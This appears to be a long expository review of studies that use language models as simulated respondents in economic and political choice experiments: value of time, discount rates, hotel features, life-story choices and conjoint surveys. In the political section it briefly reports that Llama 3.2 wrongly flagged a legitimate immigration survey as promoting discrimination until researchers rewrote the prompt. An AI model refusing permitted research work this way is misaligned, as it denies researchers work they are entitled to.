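Yan and colleagues took their 13 routes from a 2001 study of American drivers by Calfee, Winston and Stempski. Each route has a price, a travel time and either trucks on the road or none. The free route takes 40 minutes and has trucks. Paying $0.35 cuts the trip to 20 minutes, and paying $2.00 cuts it to 10. The most expensive route costs $4.00, takes 10 minutes and has no trucks. Some routes are plainly bad deals, such as one that also costs $0.35 but takes 30 minutes instead of 20. A second list has the same structure, with prices and travel times about 50% higher.

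A full ranking contains more information than a single choice. The rank-ordered logit model treats it as a series of choices, in which the respondent picks the best of the 13 routes, then the best of the remaining 12, and so on until one is left. The probability of the whole ranking is the product of 12 ordinary logit probabilities. For the route in position h, the probability is

exp(V of that route) ÷ sum of exp(V) over the routes in positions h to 13

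where V = (price coefficient × price) + (time coefficient × minutes) + (truck coefficient, if there are trucks).

The coefficients are the same at every step, on the assumption that respondents rank the worst routes as carefully as the best. The value of time is again a ratio of coefficients, multiplied by 60 to give a value per hour. Someone who values an hour at $7.92 would pay up to $1.32 to save 10 minutes. They would therefore rather drive 20 minutes for $0.35 than 10 minutes for $2.00.

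Yan and colleagues varied the simulated driver's wage, sex, age and education, as well as the purpose of the trip. They collected 60 rankings for each of the 128 combinations. GPT-4o had to write its ranking before its reasons, so the written reasons could not affect the ranking.

These simulated drivers valued their time at $7.92 an hour on average, which is within the range of human estimates from 2001, $6.02 to $10.56 after adjusting for inflation. Yan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is very similar to people at this aggregate level. A later version of their study extends the test to three language models.

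### Income changes the answer too little

The average hides a weak response to income.

| Hourly wage in the prompt | Value of an hour, GPT-4o | Share of the wage |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $6.74 | 45% |
| $25 | $7.80 | 31% |
| $35 | $8.38 | 24% |
| $50 | $8.77 | 18% |

People in the 2001 study valued their time at between 14% and 26% of their income. The simulated drivers earning $35 and $50 fall within this range, but those earning $15 and $25 are willing to pay too much to save time. A planner who used these answers to forecast toll-road traffic would probably expect too many low-paid drivers.

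Economists summarise such a relationship with the income elasticity, the percentage change in the value of time that goes with a 1% change in income. An elasticity of 1 means that the value of time is a fixed share of income, and an elasticity of 0 means that income makes no difference. Between the first and last rows of the table, the wage grows by a factor of 3.33 and the value of time by a factor of 1.30, so the elasticity is

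ln(8.77 ÷ 6.74) ÷ ln(50 ÷ 15) = 0.263 ÷ 1.204 = 0.22

The same calculation gives an elasticity of 0.29 between $15 and $25 but only 0.13 between $35 and $50, so the response weakens as the wage rises. Yan and colleagues also ran regressions that adjust for the other details in the prompt. The elasticity was again 0.22 with the original prices and ranged from 0.16 to 0.27 with five other sets of prices.

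Binsuwadan and colleagues report that comparisons between richer and poorer people usually give elasticities of 0.3 to 0.7. With an elasticity of 0.5, the value of time would have risen from $6.74 to about $12.30 instead of $8.77. But human estimates vary widely, and the latest British national study found 0.02 for commuting by bus and 0.68 for leisure trips by car. GPT-4o's 0.22 is within the range found in people, though well below the British figure for leisure driving. GPT-4o differs more clearly from people in that its elasticity hardly changed with the purpose of the trip, whereas theirs does.

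Other details in the prompt moved the value of time in plausible directions. It was 10% to 14% lower for leisure trips than for business trips, and about the same for commuting as for business. It was 3% to 7% higher for men than for women with the same wage, education and trip.

In the laptop survey, by contrast, GPT-3.5 Turbo exaggerated the effect of income. The two studies used different models, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. The prompts may have contributed, since income was the only personal fact given for the laptop shoppers, while the drivers' wage was one of several. The direction of the error in one study is a poor guide to the direction in another, and no standard correction for income would have fixed both.

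### The value of time follows the tolls

Yan and colleagues also raised the tolls on the route list to resemble those on Californian express lanes, then multiplied them by factors from one third to five thirds, without changing the travel times. They describe each list by its average price for an hour saved. The table shows the value of time that their regressions imply for one simulated driver, a woman in her twenties with a degree who earns $25 an hour and is travelling on business.

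| Average price of an hour saved on the list | Implied value of an hour |
|---|---|
| $6.60 (the 2001 prices) | $8 |
| $9.70 | $11 |
| $19.40 | $20 |
| $29.10 | $28 |
| $38.80 | $34 |
| $48.50 | $43 |

The same driver values an hour at $8 or $43 depending on the tolls in the question, and $43 is well above her wage. From the second row of the table to the last, prices rise fivefold and the value of time rises almost fourfold.

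Part of the explanation is arithmetic. If a respondent judges each route's price only relative to the others on the list, multiplying every price by five would leave the ranking unchanged. The fitted price coefficient would then be a fifth of its former size, and the estimated value of time would be five times as high. GPT-4o ranks routes in nearly this way.

People's answers also imply a higher value of time when a survey offers more expensive trade-offs, according to a 2018 study by Ojeda-Cabral, Hess and Batley that Yan and colleagues cite. Few people know what an hour of their time is worth to them, so respondents may take the listed prices as a hint about what is normal. Yan and colleagues count the shared pattern as another similarity between GPT-4o and people, though they do not compare the sizes of the two effects, only their direction.

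This sensitivity weakens the headline match. The human range of $6.02 to $10.56 is adjusted for inflation, but the matching GPT-4o prompts combine the original 2001 tolls with wages based on 2023 data. American consumer prices have risen by roughly three quarters since 2001. If the tolls had risen with them, they would have averaged nearly $12 per hour saved, and the table suggests that GPT-4o's value of time would then have been above the human range. The human benchmark is itself unusually low. Yan and colleagues note that it is below the value the US Department of Transportation recommends, and they suspect that the design of the 2001 survey is the reason.

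### Money now or more money later

In an earlier study, *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) tested how language models trade money against waiting time. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as survey participants and choose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later. The later reward came one month to three years after the first and included interest of 5% to 200% a year. At 100% interest and a one-year delay, for example, the choice was between 1,000 tokens in one month and 2,000 tokens in 13 months. Goli and Singh repeated the survey in 22 languages.

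GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22% of the time, almost regardless of the interest rate, whereas people do respond to better offers. When both rewards came at the same time, it did respond to the amounts. Goli and Singh call this a lexicographic preference, meaning that the choice depends on one attribute and the other matters only in a tie. The description is not exact, since a respondent who strictly put time first would never have chosen the later reward.

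GPT-4 did respond to interest, though it chose to wait only 16% of the time. Goli and Singh summarised its choices with a discount rate, the yearly rate at which a future payment loses value:

value today = payment ÷ (1 + discount rate)^(years of delay)

In English, with dollars instead of tokens, GPT-4's annual discount rate was 119%, while rates in earlier human experiments were 4% to 30%. At 119%, $1,000 in a year is worth $457 today, compared with $769 at 30%.

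Asking GPT-4 to explain its thinking before choosing narrowed the gap, raising the share of later rewards it chose from 16% to 34.5%. A language model's choice depends on the text before it, which now included an explanation that mentioned matters such as risk and what the money could earn elsewhere. In many languages the discount rate still exceeded 100%, higher than in any of the human studies Goli and Singh used for comparison. Giving reasons can also change people's choices, and the people in those studies had not been asked for any.

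GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, which can describe the future without a special tense. Some researchers have found the same pattern among speakers of these languages. But the order of the individual languages by patience differed considerably between the two models. In the journal version, *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* (2024), Goli and Singh warn that taking preferences directly from language models may be misleading. They recommend using the models' stated reasons to find hypotheses to test on people.

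More recent models err in the other direction. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. It expresses impatience as a number k, with

value today = payment ÷ (1 + k × days of delay)

Human participants had a discount rate (k) of 0.013, which makes $100 in 30 days worth $72 now. A Gemini model and a Claude model both had a k of 0.0016, which makes it worth $95. The study also asked two small Qwen3 models to answer as heroin users. This raised their k by a factor of about 1.6, close to the twofold difference between real heroin patients and other people, but the models' answers were far too patient for both groups.

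A single discount rate may not describe a model's choices at all. Respondents are expected to become steadily more willing to wait as the reward for waiting grows. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models tested did not, including several that reason before answering.

### Hotel rooms

Comfort is harder to price than time because it has no natural unit. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* takes its room attributes from the 2015 study of guests at a Hong Kong hotel. Each room has a city or harbour view, is on the 10th, 18th or 26th floor, and costs between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. It may also come with club access, alcohol in the free minibar, a smartphone and free cancellation. Combining these attributes gives 480 possible rooms, which the researchers paired at random into 240 choices.

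The table shows the resulting willingness to pay, in Hong Kong dollars per night, when the prompt contained no information about the user. The last row gives the total for the six features.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 | 116 | 264 | 771 |
| 26th floor instead of 10th | 133 | 169 | 170 | 352 |
| Club access | 1,874 | 1,349 | 849 | 437 |
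| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 | 304 | 165 | 226 |
| Smartphone | 1,287 | 377 | 128 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 | 712 | 439 | 122 |
| All six | 5,746 | 3,027 | 2,016 | 2,072 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's total for the fully equipped room is within 3% of the guests' total, but the model overvalues club access and free cancellation and undervalues the view and the floor, and these errors nearly offset each other. Guests valued the view most, whereas all three models put club access first and free cancellation second. A hotel that relied on the simulated answers could therefore choose the wrong features to renovate, even if it priced its best room correctly.

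Some of these values changed substantially when the researchers swapped the order of the two rooms in every pair. GPT-4o's value for the view rose from HK$116 to HK$365 and Llama's fell from HK$511 to HK$193, while Gemini's hardly moved. Llama's values for club access and cancellation are extrapolations, because no two rooms differed in price by more than HK$1,600. The researchers also tried four smaller models but left them out of the table because of problems such as always picking the first room or preferring higher prices.

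Wording also mattered. When the researchers added two sentences about beautiful boats, famous people and sunsets over the water to the description of the harbour view, the value of the view nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two models. Hotels write their own descriptions, so they could exploit this if travel assistants chose rooms in the same way.

#### Personas and past choices

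Descriptions of the user had exaggerated effects on GPT-4o and Llama as well as on Gemini. In the human study, business guests valued every feature about 25% more than leisure guests did, as one would expect if the two groups differed only in their sensitivity to price. When the user was described as a business traveller whose company pays for everything, GPT-4o's value for club access rose from HK$1,349 to HK$12,730 and Llama's from HK$1,874 to HK$9,746. When the user was described as a student on a tight budget, both models chose the cheaper room more than 95% of the time. The values for the other features therefore depended on the few remaining choices, and some make little sense. For instance, Llama's value for club access was −HK$190, compared with HK$411 among real leisure guests.

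Gemini 3.1 Pro's values for the business traveller were between 26 and 131 times its values without a persona, mostly because the price coefficient was close to zero. They are therefore a poor measure of how much the model favours a smartphone over a minibar.

A travel assistant would more often have a record of past bookings than a description of the user, so the researchers also put example choices in the prompt. Three examples in which the user took the more expensive room multiplied the value of club access by 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. Three examples in which the user took the cheaper room lowered most values but raised the value of the view, possibly because the example rooms were random and differed in more than price. A single example of the cheaper room raised most of GPT-4o's values but lowered those of the other two models.

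Combining the two kinds of information helped in one case. With the student description and three cheap examples, Llama's choices implied values of HK$582 for the view and HK$164 for cancellation, much closer to the real leisure guests' HK$726 and HK$115 than with the description alone. For GPT-4o, the same combination gave HK$77 for the view and a negative value for wine and beer. Combining the business traveller description with expensive examples turned Gemini's price coefficient positive, so there was no meaningful willingness to pay, as with the richest simulated laptop buyers.

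### Choosing for a user and predicting a person

The driving study asked GPT-4o to answer as a particular traveller would, so its answers should be judged by how well they match what people do, including their mistakes and their indifference to the small print. The hotel study asked models to choose on a user's behalf, and a good choice in that task serves the user, who may want something unusual or may want help avoiding a mistake that most people make.

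Gemini's value of HK$439 for free cancellation is far too high as a prediction of what hotel guests would pay. But an assistant that does not know whether the user's plans are firm could sensibly pay extra for a refundable room, so the hotel study treats the human values as a reference and not as the right answer. The student persona may instead value cancellation too little. Always taking the cheapest room follows the instruction to travel cheaply, but even a poor student might pay a little more for a room that can be cancelled.

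Studies of patience have given models different tasks. Goli and Singh told the model to act as a survey participant, while *EconEvals* (2025) told it to choose for a user between $100 now and another sum later. If a newer model seems more patient than an older one, the difference in wording may be part of the reason.

Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, gave Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, a short profile of a traveller and asked how much that person would pay to save an hour. They turned such answers into the coefficients of a choice model, as a starting estimate to update with real choices. Before any updating, the choice model correctly predicted whether people walked, cycled, drove or took public transport for 62% of the trips in a set of London travel diaries. When Qwen3-32B was asked to predict the mode of travel directly, it was right 44% of the time. A choice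 model fitted to other Londoners' trips reached 78%. The difference between the two ways of asking was smaller on most of their other datasets, and there was none for beer.

*Cash or Comfort?* (2025), an earlier paper by the group that ran the hotel study, asked six models how much money should make a user accept a longer wait, a longer walk or a late meal. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) extended the waiting question to users in 193 countries. The user has arrived for an appointment, has nothing else to do that day, and can get between $1 and $25 back for waiting an hour. The assistant must accept or refuse the offer, and the researchers estimated the amount at which each model switched from refusing to accepting.

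Answers varied widely between models. For European users, the average switching point was $6.30 with GLM-5.2 and $20.70 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Small changes in wording also affected some models' answers. Mistral Large 3's averages by continent were between $9 and $18 under two versions of the prompt, but under a third version its answer was the maximum of $25 for every country. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were the most consistent, and average income explained more than 80% of the variation between countries in their answers.

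He and colleagues take no position on whether an assistant should value users' time in this way. People in poorer countries may well accept less money for an hour's wait. If so, switching points that follow income could be good predictions. But if GLM-5.2 used them to make decisions for users, it would make the average African user wait an hour for little more than $1 and turn down the same offer for a user in Europe.

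## Choosing between life stories

Governments put a price on longer lives, as they do on shorter journeys, for instance when they set speed limits or environmental standards. Economists usually estimate this value from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. But the people who take such jobs may worry less about danger than others do, and few people can judge a small change in the chance of dying. A group of economists therefore asked Americans to choose between whole lives. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) put the same choices to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. Its results are among the most favourable so far for simulated respondents.

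### The stories and the respondents

Each respondent read two stories, each a few paragraphs long and describing a person's work, family, hobbies and death, then answered the question "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" In a sample story, Mia Cassopolis of Knoxville, Tennessee, loses her mother at age four, plays folk music in a band with her brothers, collects cowboy boots, never marries and dies of meningitis. The survey used 28 story templates, half about women and half about men. A research assistant had written them by early November 2022, before language models were widely available. The two people in a pair were the same sex, and their usual incomes differed by no more than a factor of five.

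Within each template, the researchers varied five details at random. The person died at an age from 60 to 90, and their household income was up to a third above or below a typical figure for the occupation. The year of death fell between 2000 and 2019, and the year of birth was calculated from it and the age. In a quarter of the pairs, one story included a sentence about hardship at work, which for Mia meant arguments with her siblings and a lack of privacy on the road. In another randomly chosen quarter, one story mentioned good health before the final illness. Because these details were random, an analyst can separate the appeal of a longer life from that of the rest of the story.

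In March and April 2025, 3,050 members of the online survey panel Prolific made six choices each, and 2,162 of them later made six more. These figures exclude people who spent less than 30 seconds on any choice or failed checks for AI use. After weighting the sample to resemble American adults, the researchers had 29,748 choices from 2,907 people.

GPT-5.4 received the same pairs one at a time and was told it was an adult American. For direct answers, the prompt ended mid-sentence, so the model only had to add the letter A or B. For reasoned answers, the model worked through the choice before answering.

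GPT-5.4 was probably not trained on the human results. The survey's public registration, *Living Large or Long* (Chandra, 2025), describes the design but contains no data, and the researchers collected the model's answers before they published any findings.

### Why the model predicts a person better than another person does

Two people who read the same pair chose the same life 61% of the time. Since each story was about equally likely to be chosen overall, the correlation between their choices is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements, or 0.22. GPT-5.4's direct answers had a correlation of 0.33 with people's choices and its reasoned answers 0.36, which correspond to agreement of 66% and 68%. GPT-5.4's answer is therefore a better guide to a stranger's choice than another person's answer is.

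Abdel Haq and colleagues explain the result with a small statistical model that separates random answers, differences in taste and the language model's accuracy. Their explanation does not require any special insight into the stranger.

Random answers come first. People who saw the same pair again about four weeks later made the same choice 74% of the time, a correlation of 0.49. Suppose that a person answers at random with probability n and otherwise chooses the life they truly prefer. Two answers by the same person are then related only if neither is random, so

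correlation between repeated answers = (1 − n)²

and n = 1 − √0.489 = 0.30. People behave as if they answered 30% of the questions by tossing a coin. Half of those tosses favour the life they prefer anyway, so they choose it about 85% of the time. GPT-5.4's repeated answers had a correlation of 0.83 when direct and 0.88 when reasoned, so its rates of random answering were only 9% and 6%.

If everyone had the same tastes, two people would agree as often as one person agrees with their own earlier answer. The gap between 0.22 and 0.49 therefore shows how much tastes differ. To convert this gap into a percentage, the statistical model assumes that the share of people who truly prefer a given life varies from pair to pair, symmetrically around one half. Under this assumption, an average of 80% of people truly prefer the more popular life in a pair, but randomness in their answers reduces this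 to 71% in the observed choices.

The last step is accuracy. A respondent that always picked the majority's true preference, apart from GPT-5.4's 9% of random answers, would have a correlation with people of

√0.489 × √0.832 × (1 − 2 × 0.204) = 0.38

The figure for GPT-5.4's direct answers is 0.326, or 86% of the ceiling. For reasoned answers, the ceiling is 0.39, and GPT-5.4 reached 92% of it. Abdel Haq and colleagues describe these percentages as the probability that the model correctly infers the majority preference. Their formulas treat a failed inference as a coin toss, which is right half the time. Random noise aside, GPT-5.4's answer therefore matches the majority in about 93% of pairs when direct and 96% when reasoned.

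The same formulas give the correlations that other predictors would reach.

| Predictor of a person's choice | Correlation | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 0.22 | 61% |
| Another person who never answers at random | 0.31 | 66% |
| The majority's true preference | 0.41 | 71% |
| The majority's true preference, with 9% random answers | 0.38 | 69% |
| GPT-5.4, direct answers | 0.33 | 66% |

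A second person who never answered at random would predict a respondent's choices almost as well as GPT-5.4's direct answers do. The majority preference does better still, because anyone with tastes of their own will sometimes side with the minority. Similarly, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) found in *Item-Mean Surrogates* that, in four other sets of survey data, predicting the average human answer for everyone was more accurate than using language models that had a description of each person. That method needs human answers to average, whereas GPT-5.4 identified the more popular life in the great majority of pairs without any human answers for these stories.

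The human correlation of 0.22 has a standard error of 0.04, which makes the later estimates imprecise too. The 95% confidence interval for the 86% runs from about 63% to beyond 100%.

The assumption that people answer at random equally often on every pair is also doubtful. In Mørkbak and Olsen's *A within-sample investigation of test–retest reliability in choice experiment surveys*, 25 people in Copenhagen chose between bags of apples for real money and faced the same choices two weeks later. People were more likely to repeat their choice when the options differed more in appeal. If the same is true of life stories, most of the inconsistency comes from pairs in which the two stories are about equally appealing.

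The 74% consistency in the life-story survey is not unusually low. In earlier choice experiments reviewed by Mørkbak and Olsen, respondents made the same choice 75% to 87% of the time over four months, 64% after six months and about half the time after a year. Inconsistent choices can still produce fairly stable valuations, because willingness to pay is a ratio of two coefficients and noise largely cancels out of it. In *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012) asked Germans about wind farms twice, eleven months apart, with three options per question. Only 59% of the choices were identical, but willingness to pay differed significantly for just one attribute.

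### The price of a longer life

Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated valuations by regressing the choices on the differences between the two lives in each pair. Income and age at death enter as logarithms, so their coefficients describe the effect of percentage differences. The table gives GPT-5.4's coefficients as multiples of the human ones, so a value of 1 means that an attribute affected the model's choices as much as it affected people's.

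| Difference between the lives | Direct answers | Reasoned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Longevity | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Hardship at work | 0.87 | 1.56 |
| Good health | 4.69 | 3.59 |
| Year of birth | 2.37 | 0.66 |
| Story shown first | −5.15 | 1.68 |

GPT-5.4's coefficients for the life attributes clearly do not all exceed 1 by roughly the same factor, as they would if it had answered like an average person with less noise. However, the figures for good health and year of birth mean little, because neither attribute had a statistically significant effect on people's choices.

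Dividing the longevity coefficient by the income coefficient gives GPT-5.4's value of longevity as a multiple of the human one:

direct answers: 1.84 ÷ 1.27 = 1.45

reasoned answers: 2.02 ÷ 0.89 = 2.27

The value of a longer life implied by GPT-5.4's choices was therefore about 45% higher than the human value when it answered directly, and about 127% higher when it reasoned first. If people would give up 10% of their income for some number of extra years, the model's direct answers imply giving up about 14% for the same years, and its reasoned answers about 21%. The value for hardship at work, calculated by the same division, was about 32% below the human one for direct answers and 75% above it for reasoned answers.

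Abdel Haq and colleagues emphasise that both direct valuations are within 50% of the human ones and that the differences are not statistically significant. Their conclusion that the direct answers are consistent with the strongest test they set relies on wide confidence intervals. The longevity interval runs from 2% below the human value to 91% above it, so the data are compatible with both an almost exact match and nearly double the human value. The hardship interval runs from 66% below to 3% above. For reasoned answers, the longevity interval is 39% to 214% above the human value, which rules out a match.

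The two errors in the direct answers also point in opposite directions. Estimating how many years of life people would give up to avoid a hard job requires the ratio of longevity to hardship, which doesn't involve income. That ratio is 2.1 times the human one for direct answers and 1.3 times for reasoned answers, so the reasoned answers are closer on this trade-off. Their poor valuations in dollars partly reflect the low weight they gave to income. Both ratios are as uncertain as the coefficients used to calculate them.

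The valuations of whole stories are better evidence than the comparison of longevity and hardship, because there are 28 of them instead of two. The regression estimates how attractive each of the 28 templates is apart from the five varied details. This estimate covers the template's family, friendships, career and cause of death. Dividing it by the income coefficient converts it to an equivalent difference in income, so a value of 0.5 makes a story as attractive as the average story with 65% more income. When the researchers plotted the valuations from GPT-5.4's direct answers against the human ones, the slope was 1.00, and the human valuations accounted for 84% of the variation. The researchers say that such an exact slope is probably a coincidence, since its standard error is 0.2. For reasoned answers, the slope was 1.28, and the human valuations accounted for 58% of the variation.

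### Direct and reasoned answers

Reasoning thus made GPT-5.4 better at predicting choices but worse at valuing longevity and hardship in dollars. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking facts in a story, which helps predict the choice, while weighing years against dollars may depend more on feeling. They did not test this explanation. They also repeated the study on six older or smaller OpenAI models. The table gives the error in each valuation as a percentage of the human value. Its last column gives the effect of being shown first as a multiple of the human effect.

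| Model | Reasoning | Correlation with people | Longevity | Hardship | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 0.28 | −5% | +20% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o mini | None | 0.26 | −72% | +34% | 3.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | None | 0.33 | −31% | −31% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | None | 0.27 | −51% | −45% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | None | 0.33 | +44% | −32% | −5.15 |
| o4-mini | Medium | 0.30 | +21% | +65% | −4.47 |
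| o3 | High | 0.36 | +42% | +76% | 1.61 |
| GPT-5.4 | Medium | 0.36 | +126% | +75% | 1.68 |

All three sets of reasoned answers overvalued both longevity and freedom from hardship, while the direct answers were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Only GPT-5.4 answered both with and without reasoning, so comparisons between the other models can't separate the effect of reasoning from other differences between them. GPT-4o, the oldest of the full-size models, came closest on the two valuations combined but predicted individual choices less well than GPT-5.4. A researcher who picked a model for its accuracy on choices could therefore get a worse estimate of the value of longevity.

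Reasoning made simulated responses less like human ones in the instant-noodle study by Moon and colleagues, which had only 52 human respondents, all in their twenties. Averaged over all the models and questions, the correlation between simulated and human responses to the promotions was 0.76 when the models answered directly, 0.72 when they reasoned freely and 0.69 when they reasoned in a set structure. Reasoning also moved the distributions of answers further from the human ones. Moon and colleagues suspect that writing out reasons commits a model to one justification and so narrows its range of answers. By contrast, in choices about delayed rewards, asking GPT-4 for an explanation first had brought its answers closer to people's.

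The order of the two stories also affected GPT-5.4's direct answers about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. Random ordering and a separate regression term keep this from distorting the valuations much, but the order effect still makes individual answers less informative. The researchers had chosen the labels A and B partly because an earlier check on GPT-4o found little average preference for either position, but this result did not carry over to GPT-5.4. Even in that check, swapping the stories changed GPT-4o's probability of choosing one of them by about 28 percentage points on average when the model was close to undecided.

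### Adding facts about the respondent

So far, GPT-5.4 was prompted only to answer as an American adult. The correlations show that about 22% of the variation in people's choices comes from preferences that everyone shares. Another 27% (0.49 minus 0.22) reflects lasting differences between people, and the remaining 51% is noise. The prompt can't capture those lasting differences, but a description of the respondent could in principle help predict them.

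Abdel Haq and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another run, they added the person's answers to eight attitude questions, such as how important it was to live a long life and how willing they were to work extra for more pay. Demographics hardly changed the correlation between the model's answers and people's choices. Adding attitudes raised it from 0.33 to 0.36 when the model answered directly, but lowered it from 0.36 to 0.33 when it reasoned first. The researchers see no meaningful improvement in either case, although the gain for direct answers is as large as the gain from reasoning alone.

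The descriptions changed the model's choices more than asking again did, and they made its reasoned answers less consistent. With both demographics and attitudes in the prompt, the slope for the reasoned story valuations fell from 1.28 to 0.41. The error in the value of longevity shrank in three of the four runs with added information, but the value was still too high in all four.

One possible reason is that the descriptions contained little information relevant to these choices. Another is that the model used that information poorly. Ahn and colleagues found evidence of the second problem in a different set of surveys. With people's earlier survey records in the prompt, GPT-4.1 accounted for 4.4% of the variation around the average answers. A simple regression on the same records, trained on other participants' answers to each question, accounted for 9%.

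### The revelation conjecture

Abdel Haq and colleagues present their study as a test of what they call the revelation conjecture, that a suitably prompted language model can provide statistical information about human preferences. In its weakest form, the conjecture is only that estimates from the model's choices and from human choices are not independent. In its strongest form, it is that the two estimates are equal apart from sampling error. Each test applies to one population, one set of choices and one method of estimation, so success with life stories does not show that the conjecture holds for choices between hotel rooms or toothpastes.

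The weak form is easy to satisfy. A model whose valuations were always three times too high would satisfy it, but would be useful only to someone who already had enough human data to discover the factor of three. The 28 story valuations support a considerably stronger claim, but the dollar values of longevity and hardship are too uncertain to show whether the strong form holds.

The conjecture is about a representative member of the population and explicitly does not cover whether a model's answers reproduce the distribution of human answers. GPT-5.4's direct answers do not reproduce that distribution. Given the same pair repeatedly, the model picks the same life about 96% of the time on average, while people split 71% to 29%. The distribution matters for the original survey because Chandra lists estimates of how preferences for longevity are distributed across the population as a benefit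 of the method.

Describing each person separately does not fully restore the variation in people's answers. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) gave six recent models the profiles of 93,901 people in 66 countries and territories and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction. All six correctly predicted that average life satisfaction rises with income, though they made the rise somewhat too steep. But the standard deviation of their predictions within income groups was too small, by 24% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 60% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and amounts in between for the other four.

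The models did capture where life satisfaction varied most. Among real people in the lowest income group, its standard deviation was about 45% above the average for all groups. In Claude Sonnet 5's predictions, it was 58% above the average, though that average was much smaller than the real one. A researcher could learn from such predictions that life satisfaction varies more among poor people than among most richer people, but could not reliably estimate how many poor people are very dissatisfied.

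## Six political choice experiments repeated with models

*Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, which Hung, Midha, Wu and Zhang published in September 2026, covers six political choice experiments and models from three companies, compared with one survey and one company's models in the life-story study. The original human studies appeared between 2013 and 2022. One is about climate migration, one about global climate agreements, one about immigration to the United States and one about new housing. The other two examine how a candidate's sex and family life affect support. Some have several versions, such as separate surveys about candidates for Congress and for president, for 13 setups in all.

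Each simulated respondent was based on a real one. The prompt gave the model that person's demographics and, as far as the records allowed, the same pairs of profiles the person had seen. In the immigration study, the model might answer as a 35-year-old centrist from California with a college education and a middle income. It had to act as an immigration official and choose between two applicants who differed in up to nine attributes, including profession, country of origin and command of English. It named its choice before giving its reasons.

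The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Llama 3.2 (3B) and Llama 3.3 (70B) from Meta, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. Hung and colleagues ran every setup at a temperature of 0.5 and repeated four of the six studies at 0 and 1, for a total of 165 runs. Llama 3.2's safeguards at first wrongly flagged the immigration survey as an attempt to promote discrimination, so the researchers wrote a longer prompt and used it throughout. With that prompt, more than 97% of the replies in every run contained a usable choice.

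### The average marginal component effect

Most of these profiles have no price, so political scientists seldom report willingness to pay. They usually report the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. This is the change in the probability that respondents choose a profile when one attribute moves from one level to another, averaged over all the combinations of the other attributes. Suppose that applicants differ only in language and profession, and that respondents choose them this often:

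| | Teacher | Construction worker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent English | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Broken English | 45% | 25% | 35% |

Fluent English raises an applicant's chances by 25 percentage points among teachers and by 35 among construction workers. Its AMCE is the average of the two, or 65 − 35 = 30 points.

An AMCE can have the opposite sign to the majority's preference. As *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) notes, it averages over both the direction and the strength of people's preferences. If 60% of voters choose women 5 points more often than men and 40% choose them 20 points less often, the AMCE of being a woman is 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5 points, although most voters favour women.

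An AMCE also shrinks when answers are noisy, whereas in willingness to pay the noise largely cancels out. Clayton and colleagues, who repeated these six studies and two others with new human participants, derive the size of the effect. If a share e of answers contradicts the respondent's real preference, then

observed AMCE = true AMCE × (1 − 2e)

Participants gave the same answer to a repeated question 77% of the time on average, which implies that the error rate e is about 13%. The observed human effects are therefore about 73% of the true ones. A simulated respondent with exactly the same tastes as the participants and no noise would show effects 36% larger than the published ones.

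### The tests and their pass marks

Hung and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, along with the pass marks for the first three tests in this table.

| Test | What it compares | Pass mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute shares | How often each level appears among the chosen profiles | Hellinger distance below 0.3 and correlation above 0.7, both with 95% confidence | Passed by every model in every setup |
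| Whole profiles | Which complete combinations of levels respondents chose | No statistically significant difference | Failed in 121 of 165 runs |
| Individual choices | Each simulated choice and that of the real counterpart | F1 score above 0.7 | Never passed |
| Signs | Share of AMCEs with the same direction | Above 70% | Usually passed or nearly passed |
| Pattern | Correlation between simulated and human AMCEs | Above 0.7 with 95% confidence | Strong in two studies, mixed in the rest |
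| Size | Typical error in the AMCEs (root mean squared error) | Below 0.05, or 5 percentage points | Often failed |
| Coverage | Share of simulated AMCEs inside the human 95% confidence interval | Above 70% | Rarely passed |
| Stability | Variation between models or temperatures, relative to sampling error | Ratio of 1 or less | Often failed between models |

### Shares, profiles and single choices

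The perfect record on attribute shares is less impressive than it looks, because the design of the survey largely fixes those shares. Suppose that half of all the applicants shown are women, that people choose a woman 55% of the time, and that the model does so 45% of the time. The model then has the opposite preference. The Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, is nevertheless only

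√0.55 − √0.45 = 0.07

When an attribute has two equally common levels, opposite preferences fail the test only if they are at least as strong as 71% against 29%. The correlation test is probably easy to pass for a similar reason. Each level of a two-level attribute appears in about half of the chosen profiles, and each level of a ten-level attribute in about a tenth, so even choosing at random would produce shares that correlate strongly with the human shares. The correlation between AMCEs excludes this built-in agreement, and several setups scored poorly on that measure.

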